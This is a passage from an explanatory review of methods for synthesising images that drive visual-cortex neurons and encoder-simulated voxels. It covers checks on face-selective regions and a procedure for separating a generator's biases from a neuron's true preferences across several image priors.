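- **Separate scans.** They measured how closely the parts of photographs that drove each simulated voxel matched heads. In the EBA and the word-form area, this score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 with the voxel's face selectivity in the scans used to locate the regions.
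- **Training without people.** They retrained the FFA network after removing every photograph that contained a person. It still classed 1,935 voxels as selective for heads, compared with 2,192 before, although the typical match with heads fell from about 0.13 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first two checks support the encoders' predictions for photographs, but none of the three measures how a voxel responds to its synthesised image.

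When the training images contained no people, the optimised images for the FFA showed concentric circles. Khosla and Wehbe note that earlier studies had found strong FFA responses to such patterns, which independently supports the result but doesn't show that circles drive the FFA more than faces do.

### Testing the features that recur

Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid mistaking a generator's habits for a neuron's preference. Their experiment and that of Khosla and Wehbe suggest a general procedure:

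1. Keep the neuron or encoder fixed and repeat the search under several priors, such as a smoothness penalty, DeePSim, BigGAN and a diffusion model.
2. Run the same generators for other targets, and also without any target, to find out what they tend to draw anyway.
3. Keep the features that appear more often for the chosen target under each prior that can draw them.
4. Show these features alone, then show the original images without them, and record the responses.

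The second step is easy to overlook. If 60% of a generator's images for the FFA contain faces, but 55% of its images for the PPA do too, the first figure is only weak evidence that the FFA prefers faces.

The priors should also have different biases. BigGAN and most diffusion models learned from photographs, which tend to show whole objects near the centre, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between BigGAN and a smoothness penalty. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) uses another kind of prior, adjusting the shape, surface and position of a three-dimensional object and rendering a picture of it. It was tested on simulated V4 neurons. The rendered image may look like a solid object even if the neuron responds only to a flat pattern, but the researcher can change the object's shape and surface separately.

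A feature that appears with only one generator may still matter. In V1, BigGAN failed at sites where DeePSim succeeded every time, so keeping only the features that appeared with both generators would have discarded the useful result. Trying to reproduce a picture of the feature with each generator, as Wang and Ponce did with photographs, would show which generators can produce it.

Recurrence across priors also doesn't rule out an error in the encoder. If the encoder wrongly gives weight to hairlines, they may appear under every prior. A search guided directly by a neuron's responses avoids this error because it uses no encoder, but hairlines may still recur because they usually accompany the feature that drives the neuron.

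For this reason, the final step needs recordings. The procedure of Lad and colleagues could supply some of the images. A language model used their description of a neuron's preferred feature to write 15 prompts that kept the feature while changing the object, material and scene. One description specified dark rounded objects with bright highlights against a pale background. Researchers could record the neuron's actual responses to images made in this way.

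A direct test of the PIT site that produced the bird would use the curved edge alone, the bird with a straight neck, and the same curve in a cup or a car. The recordings should separate the early and late parts of the response, because a whole object might add to the firing only after 110 milliseconds.
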